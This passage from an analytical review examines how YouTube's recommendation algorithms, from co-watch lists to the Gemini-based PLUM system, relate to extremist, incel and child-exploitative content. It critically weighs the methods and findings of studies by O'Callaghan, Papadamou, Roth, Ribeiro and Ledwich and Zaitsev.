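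They attribute the Islamist links to shared keywords and topics, such as "jihad", but they didn't isolate the cause, and YouTube's list also reflected shared viewing. The #WhatIS video explaining "jihad" had the most incoming links of the eight. It also had 845 dislikes and 1,474 likes, so about 36% of its ratings were dislikes, compared with 9% or less for each of the others. This suggests that a hostile audience had found the video. If those people also watched Islamist or anti-Muslim videos, shared viewing could have produced the same links without shared keywords.

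A follow-up, *Algorithmic Recommendations’ Role for the Interrelatedness of Counter-Messages and Polluted Content* (2023), covered two more campaigns and 35,982 videos, of which researchers hand-coded 5,400. It found strong but indirect connections to harmful content, and one possible cause was how a campaign sets up its videos on YouTube. The first study had also pointed to a difference in setup. The #WhatIS videos were on seven established channels with varied audiences, while all the ExitUSA videos were on one small channel of their own.

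*Threat and Remedy* (Rieger and Haim, 2026) cites both studies as evidence that YouTube's algorithm amplifies extremist content even around awareness campaigns. Neither study's network shows amplification, because that would require knowing how much extremist content people would have met without the recommendations. The networks do give good reason to think that a video against extremism can sit close to extremist content.

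### From topics to distances

Later systems replaced lists of topics with vectors, rows of numbers that work like coordinates on a map with hundreds of dimensions. Two videos are similar if they are close together on the map.

*Collaborative Deep Metric Learning for Video Understanding* (Lee, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues, 2018) used shared viewing to decide which videos should be close together on the map. The Google team started with 278 million YouTube videos that each had at least 1,000 views. Each training example contained one video, another that people had watched next to it in a session, and a third usually chosen at random. Training adjusted the map until the first was closer to the second than to the third. The software computed each position from images and sound alone, so it could also place a video that nobody had watched.

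The system placed videos close together when it predicted that the same people would watch them, so content-based similarity and shared viewing are hard to separate here. A new political rant that looked and sounded like older ones would be placed near them, and near other videos their viewers liked, before it had its own audience.

Lee and colleagues tested how well the system could find the established videos that people watched with new ones. Its top ten results earned about 13% of the highest possible score. When it had to find new videos to go with established ones, it earned about 10%. Google's earlier demonstration, *Content-based Related Video Recommendations*, used the same idea but relied only on pictures and represented each video with 1,024 numbers.

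The 2016 system of Covington and Adams put viewers on the map too. It turned a viewer's history and current context into a vector u, and gave each video i a vector vᵢ. As *System Overview* (2020), a set of notes on their paper, explains, the estimated probability that the viewer watches video i next is

P(i) = exp(vᵢ · u) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ · u)

The dot product vᵢ · u multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. It is large when the vectors point the same way. The system recommends the videos with the largest dot products. Google's teaching page *Retrieval* describes using the same map to find related videos by starting from the vector of the video now playing instead of the viewer's.

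Systems that compare videos as vectors face the same choice as earlier systems about whether to normalise for popularity. Frequently watched videos tend to have longer vectors, and Google's *Candidate generation overview* notes that the dot product therefore favours them. Cosine similarity compares only the vectors' direction, which gives obscure videos a better chance.

Similarity still only made a video a candidate for recommendation. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) describes a large video platform's ranking system, which balances several competing goals and tries to correct for the fact that people can only click what they are shown.

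### How PLUM turns videos into words

In *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, October 2025), engineers at YouTube and Google DeepMind adapted Google's Gemini language model to predict which video a person will watch next. The system generates recommendations much as a chatbot generates text. It already supplies candidates for both long videos and Shorts, YouTube's short vertical videos, in several main parts of the site.

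A language model works with a limited vocabulary, and YouTube has billions of videos, so PLUM first gives each video a short code called a Semantic ID. PLUM starts with several vectors that describe the video's content, which can cover its text, images and sound. It processes each vector separately, joins the results and condenses them into a single vector.

PLUM then compresses that vector in stages, much like rounding 0.734 one digit at a time. The nearest tenth is 0.7, which leaves 0.034. The nearest hundredth to that is 0.03, which leaves 0.004. The code is then 7-3-4, and numbers whose codes start with 7 are roughly similar. For a vector, PLUM first finds the closest of 2,048 standard vectors and subtracts it, then matches the remainder against 1,024 more, then 512, and so on. Training sometimes uses only the first few levels, which forces the early codes to carry the broad meaning.

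Content alone would give similar codes to videos that look alike, so the engineers added shared viewing. In each batch of training videos, video i has a partner i⁺ that appeared with it in people's viewing. Training tries to increase

exp(sim(i, i⁺)) / Σⱼ exp(sim(i, j))

where sim is the dot product of two videos' vectors and the sum runs over the batch. The fraction grows when a video moves closer to its partner and further from the others. As a result, videos that people watch together tend to get similar Semantic IDs.

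The engineers also tested the system with parts removed. The full system had the correct next video among its first ten predictions 14.4% of the time. This fell to 12.6% without the shared-viewing step and to 12.8% with only one content vector per video. Adding shared viewing therefore helped about as much as adding more content vectors, at least in this small test, which didn't use people's watch histories.

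Next, the engineers trained Gemini to use Semantic IDs. Half the training examples were watch histories written as sequences of these IDs, and half paired a video's ID with its title, description, captions or topics. A final round of training used real clicks, with more weight on those that seemed to lead to a good experience. The input to the version that suggests what to watch next includes the video now playing, information about the viewer and roughly the last 100 videos they watched. The model generates several Semantic IDs, and the system looks up the videos they belong to. More than 95% of the generated IDs match a real video.

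PLUM has no separate list of related videos. Similarity is built into the Semantic IDs, and the current video is one part of a longer input. This makes it much harder to explain why PLUM suggested a particular video than it would be with a co-watch count.

PLUM could separate videos with opposing stances better than topic matching did, because captions contain the argument as well as the subject. The shared-viewing step should also push the codes for the scholar's rebuttal and the propaganda video apart if they have separate audiences, but it would pull them together if the same people watch both. The PLUM paper reports no test on political videos, so we don't know which effect is stronger.

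### More videos, but which ones?

He and colleagues compared PLUM with YouTube's best existing candidate generator, which stores a separate vector for each of roughly ten million videos. They counted how many different videos made up 95% of each system's impressions, or appearances of a recommendation on someone's screen. PLUM's count was 2.60 times as high for long videos and 13.24 times as high for Shorts, so its recommendations were much less concentrated on a small number of popular videos.

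Viewers were also 42% more likely to click the long videos PLUM recommended and 33% more likely to click the Shorts. They watched the long videos for 28% less time per view but got through a larger fraction of each one, which suggests that PLUM chose shorter videos. When the engineers added PLUM's candidates to the live site, total views of long videos were 0.80% higher than when they gave the old system the same number of extra places.

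The 2.60 figure counts different videos, not how often each one appeared. Suppose the old system needed a million long videos to reach 95%, and one in a thousand was politically extreme. If PLUM drew on 2.6 million videos with the same mix, the number of extreme videos shown would rise from 1,000 to 2,600. Small extreme channels would have a better chance of finding viewers, but the share of impressions that went to extreme videos could rise, fall or stay the same.

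PLUM may also have changed the mix of harmless and extreme videos. It may have added mainly harmless videos with small audiences, or replaced a few very popular extreme videos with many obscure harmless ones. To find out, someone with YouTube's data would have to label the additional videos and count their impressions after ranking and the demotion of borderline videos. The PLUM paper does not include this breakdown.

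The figure also covers all viewers together. If a system sent each viewer deeper into a different niche, it could show a much wider range of videos across the site while each person's recommendations became narrower.

### Does generating recommendations narrow them?

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, tested this kind of narrowing in a simulation with two recommenders that generate item codes, as PLUM does, and two conventional ones that score each item separately. TIGER, one of the two that generate codes, introduced the type of Semantic ID that PLUM builds on.

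The simulated customers were language models with profiles based on real Amazon purchase histories, about 4,900 for office products and 19,400 for toys. In each round, the recommender offered every customer five products, the customer chose one, and the researchers retrained the recommender on the choices. They repeated this 15 times.

Recommendations narrowed in most cases, but generally more slowly with the code-writing systems. Those systems also kept different customers' lists more distinct. For office products, the average overlap between two customers' lists in the last round (the number of shared items divided by the number on either list) was 0.22 and 0.14 for the conventional systems, compared with 0.11 for TIGER and 0.06 for OneRec, the other code-writing system. All four systems still concentrated increasingly on popular products.

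TIGER's recommendations narrowed much more in the first code of each ID than in the last. Entropy, a standard measure of variety, fell by 54% for the first code but by only 13% for the last. The ten most common first codes accounted for 27% of TIGER's office recommendations at the start and 87% by the end. Customers were getting a fair variety of products from within a few broad groups. On YouTube, the equivalent would be a viewer who sees many different videos, nearly all of them about politics. A count of distinct videos would not reveal this kind of content rabbit hole.

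The data used to build the codes also affected how much variety the models lost. For office products, TIGER lost more variety when the codes came from purchase patterns than when they came from product descriptions. For toys, OneRec lost more variety in its finer codes when they came from product descriptions. PLUM combines content with shared viewing, so neither result applies to it directly. Larger models kept more variety. After 15 rounds with toys, the largest version of OneRec still used 129 of its 256 possible first codes, while the smallest used 63.

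Yang and colleagues ran each setup once and did not check their simulated customers against real behaviour. The customers also had to pick one of the five products every time, whereas a bored viewer can search for something else or close the page. The comparison between systems is more reliable than the estimate of how fast recommendations narrow, but even the comparison may not carry over from shopping to video. The simulation could show recommendations narrowing but not escalating, because office products and toys have no scale from moderate to extreme.

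## Early measurements: extreme-right channels, incel videos and children's videos

Several years before Tufekci's essay, researchers were recording where YouTube's related videos led. *Down the (white) rabbit hole* (O'Callaghan, Greene and colleagues, 2015) began with YouTube links that extreme-right Twitter accounts posted between June 2012 and May 2013. The links pointed to 26,460 channels in the English-language set and 3,046 in the German-language set.

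### Extreme-right channels and their neighbours

The researchers sampled up to 50 videos from each channel and used YouTube's public data service to find the ten videos most closely related to each one, giving up to 500 related videos per channel. They combined each channel's lists into one ranking of related channels and kept the top ten. This method favours channels that appear often in the lists over those that appear once or twice.

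To decide which channels were extreme, the researchers used software that finds topics, or groups of words that tend to occur together, in videos' titles, descriptions and keywords. It produced 80 topics for the English set. After looking at the main words and some of the channels for each topic, the researchers labelled 27 topics as extreme right, 39 as something else and eight as a mixture. The other six corresponded to foreign languages. They then labelled each channel according to its strongest topics. This method classified 6,573 of the English starting channels (about 25%) and 1,123 of the German ones (about 37%) as extreme right.

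Most of the channels related to these were also extreme right. O'Callaghan and colleagues published the overall shares only as a chart, but they report that extreme-right channels made up more than half in both languages, whether they counted only the top related channel or all ten. The starting channel's own category, such as anti-Islam or neo-Nazi, always had the largest share. Other material became more common further down the lists, such as ordinary music in the lists for neo-Nazi bands' channels. In a summary for VOX-Pol, a research network on online extremism, O'Callaghan gives the example of a tweeted video whose top four recommendations all appeared to be about white supremacism.

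The share depends on which channels the researchers counted. They left out about a third of all related channels because these didn't match any topic well enough to classify. The topics came only from the starting channels, so a channel about something that extreme-right Twitter users never linked to, such as gardening, would have been especially likely to be left out. If a third of the channels in the top-ten lists were also left out, a bare majority of the rest could be as little as a third of the total.

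Some of the topic labels were also very broad. The researchers checked their topics against YouTube's automatic video labels and found them consistent. But YouTube's labels for one "populist" topic included Occupy Wall Street, a left-wing protest movement, and those for a German "anti-Islam" topic included the Salafi movement and Pierre Vogel, a Salafi preacher. The software could identify that a channel was about Islam but not its position on it. Topic matching has the same problem distinguishing propaganda from rebuttals.

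O'Callaghan and colleagues also found that 94% of the extreme-right starting channels appeared in the top-ten list of at least one other. They took this as further evidence of a closed "ideological bubble". This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the 6,573 English channels had up to 65,730 places in their top-ten lists, and listing 94% of the channels (6,186) once each would fill only 9.4% of those places.

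All these figures measure how often extreme channels lead to other extreme channels. Before calculating the shares, the researchers dropped every starting channel that wasn't extreme right, so the results don't show how often an ordinary channel leads to an extreme one. They also looked only one hop ahead, so their statement that immersion in a bubble is "almost certain" for someone who opens an extreme-right channel goes well beyond what they measured.

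The researchers anticipated the objection that a related-video list is supposed to show related videos, and accepted that it was partly right. To answer it fully, we would need to know how often videos from ordinary channels lead to related videos in the same category. For comparison, they cited an earlier study of general YouTube videos, but reported its result inconsistently. The 2013 version of their paper, *The Extreme Right Filter Bubble*, gives a 25% chance that a related video is in a *different* category, while the 2015 version gives a 25% chance that it is in the *same* category. If the 2013 version is correct, the extreme-right channels may not have been unusual in this respect.

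### Starting from ordinary videos

Kostantinos Papadamou led two studies that measured arrival. Both used blind walks, in which software follows recommendations at random.

The incel study, *How over is it?*, used two networks of videos and their top ten recommendations, collected in autumn 2019. One network started from about 6,500 videos that people had linked on Reddit forums about incels, including forums that oppose incels. The other, a control, started from about 5,800 random videos linked anywhere on Reddit. In each network, the researchers ran 1,000 walks of five hops from ordinary videos and 1,000 from incel-related ones.

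Papadamou, Papasavva and colleagues (2019), in *Disturbed YouTube for Kids*, studied videos that use familiar cartoon characters in scenes unsuitable for small children. Their software entered a search term, picked one of the top ten results, and followed recommendations for ten hops. It did this 100 times for each term. Some terms were for ordinary cartoons, and others came from the titles of disturbing videos, with the inappropriate words removed.

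The last column of the table gives the chance of finding at least one such video if every hop were a random pick from all the videos the researchers had collected. For the control network, this is 1 − 0.985⁵, or about 7%.

| Starting point | Hops | Walks that found at least one | Share of such videos in the collection | Chance with random picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary videos, control network | 5 | 6.3% | 1.5% | 7% |
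| Ordinary videos, incel-forum network | 5 | 10.8% | 2.9% | 14% |
| Searches for ordinary cartoons | 10 | 1.3% | 0.45% | 4% |
| Searches based on disturbing videos' titles | 10 | 3.5% | 1.05% | 10% |

In every row, following recommendations found such videos no more often than random picks would have. The incel study concludes that YouTube's recommendations nudge people towards extreme content, but this comparison gives little support for that. It also acknowledges that someone browsing casually is unlikely to end up in a region dominated by incel videos. In both studies, walks that found such a video mostly did so within the first hop or two, so there was no sign of a gradual move towards extreme content.

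The researchers built the collections by following recommendations, which weakens the comparison. If YouTube was already promoting incel videos, the promotion would show up in the 1.5% as well as in the walks. The control network shows some sign of this, since incel-related videos made up 1.1% of its starting videos and 1.5% of its whole collection. In the other network, the share fell from 4.5% to 2.9%. The collection based on disturbing videos' titles also included videos from channels that parents and others had reported, which probably raised its share.

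Both studies also counted the links between videos, which shows how well each type of video held on to a walker.

| Collection | Links from other videos that led to such a video | Links from such videos that led to another |
|---|---|---|
| Incel, control network | 1.5% | 10.3% |
| Incel, incel-forum network | 2.9% | 19.7% |
| Unsuitable for children, ordinary cartoons | 0.26% | 4.5% |
| Unsuitable for children, based on disturbing videos | 0.64% | 3.3% |

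In both networks, an incel-related video was about seven times as likely as an ordinary one to lead to an incel-related video. This is good evidence of a content rabbit hole, although at least four in five links from incel-related videos led to other content. The share of links that stayed was far below the majority that O'Callaghan and colleagues found, but they counted channels rather than videos, merged many lists into one, and used categories broad enough that a link from a street movement to a Eurosceptic party would count as staying. YouTube had also begun to demote borderline videos by 2019, but because the methods differed, the gap between the results does not measure how much YouTube had improved.

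### Errors in the labels

Small labelling errors matter a lot when the videos being counted are rare. The incel study labelled a video as incel-related if at least one term from a list of 200 appeared in its transcript and at least three appeared in its comments. This matched a researcher's judgement for 83% of a sample of 1,000 videos. If the rule wrongly flagged one ordinary video in a hundred, about 290 of the 428 flagged videos in the control network would be mistakes. Some of the flagged videos may have been harmless ones that incels had commented on heavily, such as videos of women discussing feminism. A viewer who reached one of those might see unpleasant comments, but the video itself would not be incel propaganda.

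The children's study, by contrast, probably undercounted disturbing videos. Its software flagged 338 videos during the walks, and the researchers confirmed that 84.6% of them, or about 286, were disturbing. They then checked 300 of the 176,619 videos that the software had classified as appropriate and found that 1.6% of those were disturbing too. At that rate, the software would have missed about 2,800 disturbing videos, about ten times as many as it found.

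If so, nearly 1.8% of the videos on the walks were disturbing, and if they were spread evenly, about one walk in six would have included at least one. This estimate is very rough because the sample contained only about five missed videos, but it suggests that the 1.3% and 3.5% are minimum figures. The comparison with random picks should be more reliable, because the same software labelled both groups of videos.

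Content-based similarity may help explain how such videos ended up close to harmless ones in recommendations. Papadamou and colleagues found that disturbing videos used the same tags as suitable videos and the same characters' names in their titles. They suspect that uploaders did this deliberately to get the videos recommended to small children. The disturbing videos in their hand-labelled set had been online for an average of 942 days, and by May 2019 YouTube or the uploaders had removed only 20.5% of them.

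### Does watching more bring more?

*How over is it?* also reports that people who keep watching incel-related videos get recommendations for more of them. In the control network, the chance that the next video was incel-related rose from 2.1% after one such video to 17.7% after five in a row. In the other network it rose from 4.1% to 30.1%.

But the walkers had no viewing history, and each video in a network had the same ten recommendations regardless of how a walker had reached it. YouTube therefore could not have been responding to what the walker had watched.

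The pattern can arise from the layout of the links alone. Suppose half of all incel videos have no incel videos among their recommendations, while in the other half, 40% of recommendations are incel videos, all from that same half. A walker who starts on a random incel video has a 20% chance of moving to another. After that move, the walker must be in the well-connected half, so the chance of moving to a third is 40%, twice as high even though the recommendations have not changed.

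The percentages for the walks are also hard to trust. If only 2.1% of 1,000 walks moved from one incel-related video to another, and 5.4% of those moved to a third, only about one walk would have reached three in a row. The later percentages must come from very few walks or from some other procedure. The count of links is more reliable, and it shows that some incel-related videos formed well-connected clusters. In the control network, 8.6% of incel-related videos had incel-related videos for more than half of their recommendations.

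### When the grouping itself is the harm

In 2019 Jonas Kaiser, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Yasodara Córdova, researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, found that YouTube had grouped together innocent videos of children from unconnected families. They were studying YouTube in Brazil and, according to Gizmodo, used a server that followed recommendations thousands of times to build a map. Boing Boing, quoting the New York Times' report, adds that YouTube often recommended the children's videos to people who had been watching sexual material. Labels for individual videos would have missed this pattern, because each video was innocent. Many of the families did not know it was happening.

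Shared viewing could produce a group like this without anyone intending it. A family's home video is usually watched by a few relatives and friends, who have no reason to watch other families' videos. If a few strangers seek out many such videos, they will account for nearly all the shared viewing. Popularity normalisation makes this worse, because even five sessions shared with another video are a large part of the total for a home video that appears in only 40. Once YouTube shows the videos together, more people with the same interest can find them, which strengthens the links between the videos.

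Requiring a minimum number of shared sessions would block the weakest of these links, but not those between videos that had already gained a large audience this way. Content-based similarity could also have linked the videos, since many home videos look alike. The published accounts don't separate the two causes. They describe a step-by-step progression towards these videos, but give no figure for how often it happened. This progression is closer to Tufekci's idea of escalation than anything in Papadamou's walks.

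When the Times told YouTube, the company removed several videos but left many others up, according to Android Authority. The recommendations also changed, though YouTube denied changing them on purpose. YouTube's *An update on our efforts to protect minors and families* (2019) announced that the company was extending its limits on recommending borderline content to include videos of minors in risky situations. It had already applied the limits to tens of millions of videos. YouTube acknowledged that the videos broke no rules, so removing rule-breaking videos would not have solved the problem.

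### How small the neighbourhood is

In *Tubes & Bubbles*, Camille Roth and two colleagues studied how confined walks through recommendations are, regardless of subject. They took 684 starting videos, from pop hits to campaign videos for the 2019 European elections, and requested each one's recommendations repeatedly without cookies. Each video had a stable set of about 24 recommendations, which they followed for three hops.

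Many recommendations led to the same videos, so the neighbourhood reachable from each starting video averaged about 3,200 videos, rather than the nearly 14,000 it would have held without any overlap. After about two weeks, 58% of a typical video's recommendations were new, but most of the new ones had already been two or three hops away, so almost four in five of the later recommendations came from the original neighbourhood.

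Roth and colleagues then sent 100,000 random walks of up to 20 steps through each neighbourhood and measured how varied the walks were. They could not calculate what share of walks stayed within a small set of videos, because they had collected no videos outside the neighbourhood. In smaller neighbourhoods, walks visited more different videos but fewer categories. (One sentence in the paper says the reverse, but its correlations are clear.) Links in the smaller neighbourhoods were denser, so a walk could continue for longer among videos on much the same subject. Six volunteers, who didn't know which videos came from which kind of neighbourhood, also judged the recommendations in the densest neighbourhoods to be the most alike.

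The most-viewed videos tended to have the smallest and densest neighbourhoods. So recommendations keep other viewers on one subject as well as extremists, and the effect may be stronger for fans of a pop star. Links mostly stayed within a category, especially in music and in news and politics, and mostly joined videos with similar numbers of views. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, found that links between music videos led towards more popular ones.

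Links also tended to lead towards videos with a higher ratio of likes to dislikes, and Roth and colleagues conclude that recommendations do not confine people to controversial areas. But likes are a poor guide to whether a video is harmful. In the children's study, the disturbing videos had a higher share of likes than the suitable ones, and Papadamou and colleagues suspected manipulation. An extremist video that only supporters watch could also have a high share of likes.

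### Walkers without a history

Walks like these are good for showing what YouTube recommends to a user it has no data on. When incel-related videos lead to other incel-related videos seven times as often as ordinary videos do, personal taste can't explain the difference, because the walker has no viewing history. Researchers can also compare thousands of starting videos under the same conditions, which would be very difficult with real viewers.

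The walks don't show what YouTube recommends once it has a viewer's watch history. Caleb Cain's homepage, for example, would have depended mostly on what he had already watched. Personalisation could have made the recommendations around an extreme video much more extreme for him than for a new visitor. For a person who watches only cooking videos, it could have removed the extreme ones. An average from walks made without any watch history could be wrong for both of them.

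Random clicking causes a similar problem. If one of ten recommendations is an incel video, a random walker picks it 10% of the time. A person who finds it repellent never clicks on it, while a curious person might click every time. The curious viewer could stay for a long time in one of the well-connected clusters of videos that the random walker usually leaves after one click.

The labels also limit what the walks can show about escalation. Both of Papadamou's studies sorted videos into two groups, so a walk from a mild incel video to one that praises a killer would look the same as a walk in the opposite direction. *How over is it?* acknowledges that it did not test whether the videos became more extreme.

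Finally, the researchers chose where the walks began. Real viewers also reach videos through searches, subscriptions and links on other sites. O'Callaghan and colleagues found all their starting channels through Twitter, so anyone who clicked one of those links to an extreme-right video reached it without a YouTube recommendation.

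## Two readings of YouTube's political recommendations in 2019

Papadamou's walks started from general videos and seldom reached extreme ones. In 2019 two other teams studied political channels and published opposite conclusions within a few months of each other. *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, by Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, concluded that viewers were moving from milder right-wing channels to white nationalist ones, and that YouTube's recommendations made it possible to find the white nationalist channels. *Algorithmic Extremism*, by Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019), concluded that the recommendations led away from such channels.

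### Links between the groups

Ribeiro and colleagues sorted 281 channels into three groups. The intellectual dark web (85 channels) includes Joe Rogan and the psychologist Jordan Peterson, who discuss subjects like race and IQ without necessarily endorsing extreme views. The alt-lite (112) denies being white supremacist but entertains related ideas, such as the "Great Replacement" conspiracy theory. The alt-right (84) supports ideas such as a whites-only state. For comparison, the team added 68 media channels, from the Guardian to Cosmopolitan.

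They found the political channels through published lists, keyword searches and YouTube's own links between channels. For most channels, two researchers each watched at least five minutes of video and chose a label. The two agreed about 76% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. Only the most extreme channels were labelled alt-right, so Stefan Molyneux, whose self-help video started Caleb Cain off, was labelled alt-lite.

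Between May and July 2019, the team recorded 2,474,044 video recommendations and 14,283 channel recommendations from seven locations in four countries, without logging in. Channel recommendations were lists of related channels that YouTube displayed on a channel's page. For each pair of groups, the table gives the average share of one group's recommendations that led to the other.

| Pair of groups | Videos: milder to more extreme | Videos: more extreme to milder | Channels: milder to more extreme | Channels: more extreme to milder |
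|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media and intellectual dark web | 0.31% | 3.03% | 4.94% | 3.12% |
| Media and alt-lite | 0.08% | 3.24% | 4.36% | 2.82% |
| Intellectual dark web and alt-lite | 1.57% | 2.46% | 22.88% | 13.69% |
| Alt-lite and alt-right | 0.13% | 1.15% | 3.38% | 42.94% |

In all four pairs, video recommendations led towards the milder group more often than away from it. Channel recommendations led outward as far as the alt-lite, but alt-right channels pointed back to the alt-lite far more often than the alt-lite pointed to them. (The published channel figures for the alt-right add up to 117%, so at least one is wrong. If the whole error were in the 42.94%, the correct figure would still be about 26%.)

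Alt-right videos also made up 8.55% of the recommendations beside other alt-right videos, about 66 times their share beside alt-lite videos. Here too, extreme videos were hard to reach but fairly well connected to each other, although more than nine in ten recommendations beside them led elsewhere.

The team then ran 10,000 blind walks of five hops from each group, choosing each starting channel with probability proportional to its subscriber count. When the walks followed channel recommendations, about 4% of those from the alt-lite reached an alt-right channel, as did about 1.5% of those from the intellectual dark web. No intellectual dark web channel linked directly to the alt-right, so those walks passed through another group first. From media channels, 2.5% of walks reached the intellectual dark web and just under 1% reached the alt-lite.

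With video recommendations, only about one walk in 2,000 got from the alt-lite to the alt-right. Even that figure is probably too high, because the researchers didn't let the walker follow the 76% to 85% of video recommendations that led to channels outside the collection. At those rates, a viewer clicking at random would stay inside the collection for five hops less than once in a thousand tries. The same restriction inflates the share of video walks from media channels that reached the intellectual dark web (4.5%) or the alt-lite (1.5%).

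The alt-right result therefore depends on channel recommendations, and the team collected fewer than two of these per channel in each of its 22 rounds. If alt-lite channels had a proportional share of these, the 3.38% of their recommendations that led to alt-right channels would be about seven links per round. The team had also used links between channels to find some of the channels, so well-connected channels were more likely to be included. A viewer would see channel recommendations only by opening a channel's page.

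The recommendations could still be harmful. Brookings' *How YouTube helps form homogeneous online communities* describes research on the same feature and argues that a recommendation system can learn to promote extremist content even without personalisation. The links from the intellectual dark web to the alt-lite fit that argument fairly well, but the links to the alt-right are too few to add much support.

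### Commenters who moved

The better-known finding of Ribeiro and colleagues comes from comments, not from the walks. They collected 72,069,878 comments by nearly six million people and tracked which channels those people commented on each year, up to 2018. By then, about half of those who commented on alt-right channels also commented on alt-lite or intellectual dark web channels.

The team tracked people who had commented only on alt-lite or intellectual dark web videos in a given period to see whether they later commented on alt-right ones. The 2017 group had 1,251,674 people. About 12% of those the team could still follow in 2018 had commented on at least one alt-right video, which was more than 60,000 people, or about 5% of the original group. Most of them had commented on only one or two alt-right videos, while 3% to 4% of everyone the team could still follow had commented on three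 or more. Among people who had previously commented only on media channels, about 4% had commented on one or two alt-right videos and less than 1% on three or more.

Most of the difference came from the alt-lite. In the 2017 group, about 12% of people who had commented only on alt-lite channels went on to the alt-right. The figure for the intellectual dark web was about 6%, not far above that for the media channels.

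The team also traced the alt-right's audience backwards. Roughly 40% of the people who commented on alt-right videos in 2018 belonged to one of the earlier alt-lite or intellectual dark web groups, compared with about 5% who belonged to one of the media groups. This is decent evidence that a large part of the alt-right's active audience had been active in milder channels first.

Comments on extreme videos don't show that recommendations led users to them, because a comment doesn't record how the person found the video. People can also discover extreme channels through guest appearances. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that Joe Rogan interviewed Carl Benjamin, an alt-lite YouTuber, who debated the white supremacist Richard Spencer. A fan of Rogan could have looked up Benjamin and then Spencer without clicking on a recommendation.

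The dates don't match either, since the comments run to 2018 and the recommendations come from the summer of 2019. If recommendations caused the earlier migration, they must have been older ones that nobody recorded, or personalised ones that a logged-out crawler couldn't see. The team accepts this and says its work gives little insight into why people moved.

The number of alt-right videos also grew over the same years. Alt-right channels had published only a little over 20% of their videos before 2016, so people interested in right-wing politics had far more of them to comment on in 2018 than in 2014. The media channels are a weak control for this. Readers of GQ and Glamour are presumably less interested in politics of any kind, and the team describes the media group as a sanity check that isn't meant to match the other audiences.

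Some of the migration could be an artefact of the counting method. Suppose 10,000 people watch both alt-lite and alt-right videos every year and comment regularly on the alt-lite ones, but each has only a 10% chance of commenting on an alt-right video in any one year. In 2017, 9,000 of them would appear to watch only alt-lite videos. In 2018, 900 of those would comment on an alt-right video and count as having moved, though nobody's viewing had changed. Most of the 1,000 who commented on alt-right videos in 2017 would not do so in 2018, but the method cannot count them as moving back.

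Ledwich and Zaitsev raised different objections. They noted that the study left out movement from the centre to the left, that people may comment to provoke, and that few viewers comment. Peterson's most popular video had 4.7 million views and about ten thousand comments, or one for every 470 views.

The published version of the audit addresses the second point with a check of 900 random comments, 300 from each group, of which only five criticised the video. That is enough to show that comments in general are rarely critical. But prolific commenters dominate a random sample of comments, and people who left a single comment on an alt-right video may well have been more hostile. On the third point, the audit's text gives a figure of nearly one comment for every five views on alt-right channels by 2018, but the scale of its chart stops at 15 comments per thousand views.

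### Estimating what viewers saw

Mark Ledwich, a programmer in Brisbane, and Anna Zaitsev, of the University of California, Berkeley, covered 816 channels. The channels generally had more than 10,000 subscribers and devoted over 30% of their output to American politics or culture. Ledwich, Zaitsev and a volunteer each watched more than 60 hours of video and gave every channel up to four of 18 tags, such as "Libertarian", "Socialist" or "Conspiracy". A tag counted if at least two of the three chose it. Ledwich and Zaitsev then combined the tags into 13 broader groups.

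Their software visited the videos every day without an account and recorded the recommendations. To estimate how many people saw each one, they assumed that every view came with ten recommendations:

impressions from A to B = views of A × 10 × share of A's recommendations that lead to B

They then compared the impressions that each group sent with those it received. This is a reasonable measure because it doesn't favour big channels just for their size. Suppose a site has 10 million views a day, of which a news channel gets 2 million and a fringe channel gets 100,000, and each view shows ten recommendations. If YouTube recommended channels exactly in proportion to their views, 1% of the news channel's 20 million impressions would go to the fringe channel, which is 200,000. The fringe channel would send 20% of its million impressions to the news channel, also 200,000. The two flows cancel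 out, so any net flow means that YouTube recommends one side more than its existing popularity would explain.

Ledwich and Zaitsev found large net flows of recommendations towards mainstream outlets. Of the recommendations shown beside videos from centrist and left-leaning mainstream media, 51% led to the same group, 18.2% to the "Partisan Left" group (which includes CNN) and 11% to the "Partisan Right" (which includes Fox News). Conspiracy channels sent the Partisan Right 5.5 million more impressions than they received from it. The 37 "White Identitarian" channels received almost no recommendations from other channels, and very few even from each other.

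The two researchers tested four claims against these flows. They found partial support for the claim that recommendations keep viewers of radical content in a bubble, because recommendations from most groups favoured the same group, though those from the conspiracy and White Identitarian groups hardly did. They rejected the claims that YouTube favours the right, that it exposes people to more extreme content than they would otherwise seek out, and that it leads mainstream viewers to the extreme right.

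Ledwich and Zaitsev had no good basis for rejecting the claim that YouTube exposes people to more extreme content than they would otherwise seek out, because they had no data on what people would have watched without the recommendations. They also write that YouTube "actively discourages" visits to extremist content, but a system that simply preferred large broadcasters would produce the same flows. Socialist and social justice channels lost out as well, and Ledwich and Zaitsev themselves observe that the losing channels are all independent of big media companies.

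A channel can also get a lot of exposure when the net flow runs away from it. If the news channel in the example sent 150,000 impressions a day to the fringe channel and received 200,000, the net flow would be towards the news channel, but the fringe channel would still appear beside the news 150,000 times a day. This matters less for the White Identitarian channels, which received almost no recommendations.

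The 10,000-subscriber minimum is a more serious problem. Ledwich and Zaitsev justified it by saying that YouTube was unlikely to recommend tiny channels, which assumes part of what they set out to test. Any recommendations of small extreme channels would be missing from the flows.

### Why the conclusions differ

| | Ribeiro and colleagues | Ledwich and Zaitsev |
|---|---|---|
| Channels | 349 | 816 |
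| Labels | Three political groups and media | 18 tags, combined into 13 groups |
| Recommendations | Videos and channels | Videos |
| Measure | Share of links, and walks | Estimated impressions |
| Weighting | Subscribers, for the start of a walk | Views |
| Date | May to July 2019 | 2019, published in December |
| Viewer | Logged out | Logged out |
| Other evidence | Comments up to 2018 | None |

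The two studies largely agree on video recommendations. Both found that these recommendations led from more extreme channels to milder ones more often than the reverse, and almost never led to the most extreme group. The radicalization pathway in the first study comes from channel recommendations and comments, neither of which Ledwich and Zaitsev analysed.

Weighting by views doesn't explain the disagreement. The 16 most-viewed media channels in the first study had about 8.7 billion views, and the top 16 alt-lite channels about 3.3 billion. If we multiply the shares in the first table by these totals, video recommendations from the alt-lite to the media still outnumber those in the other direction by about fifteen to one.

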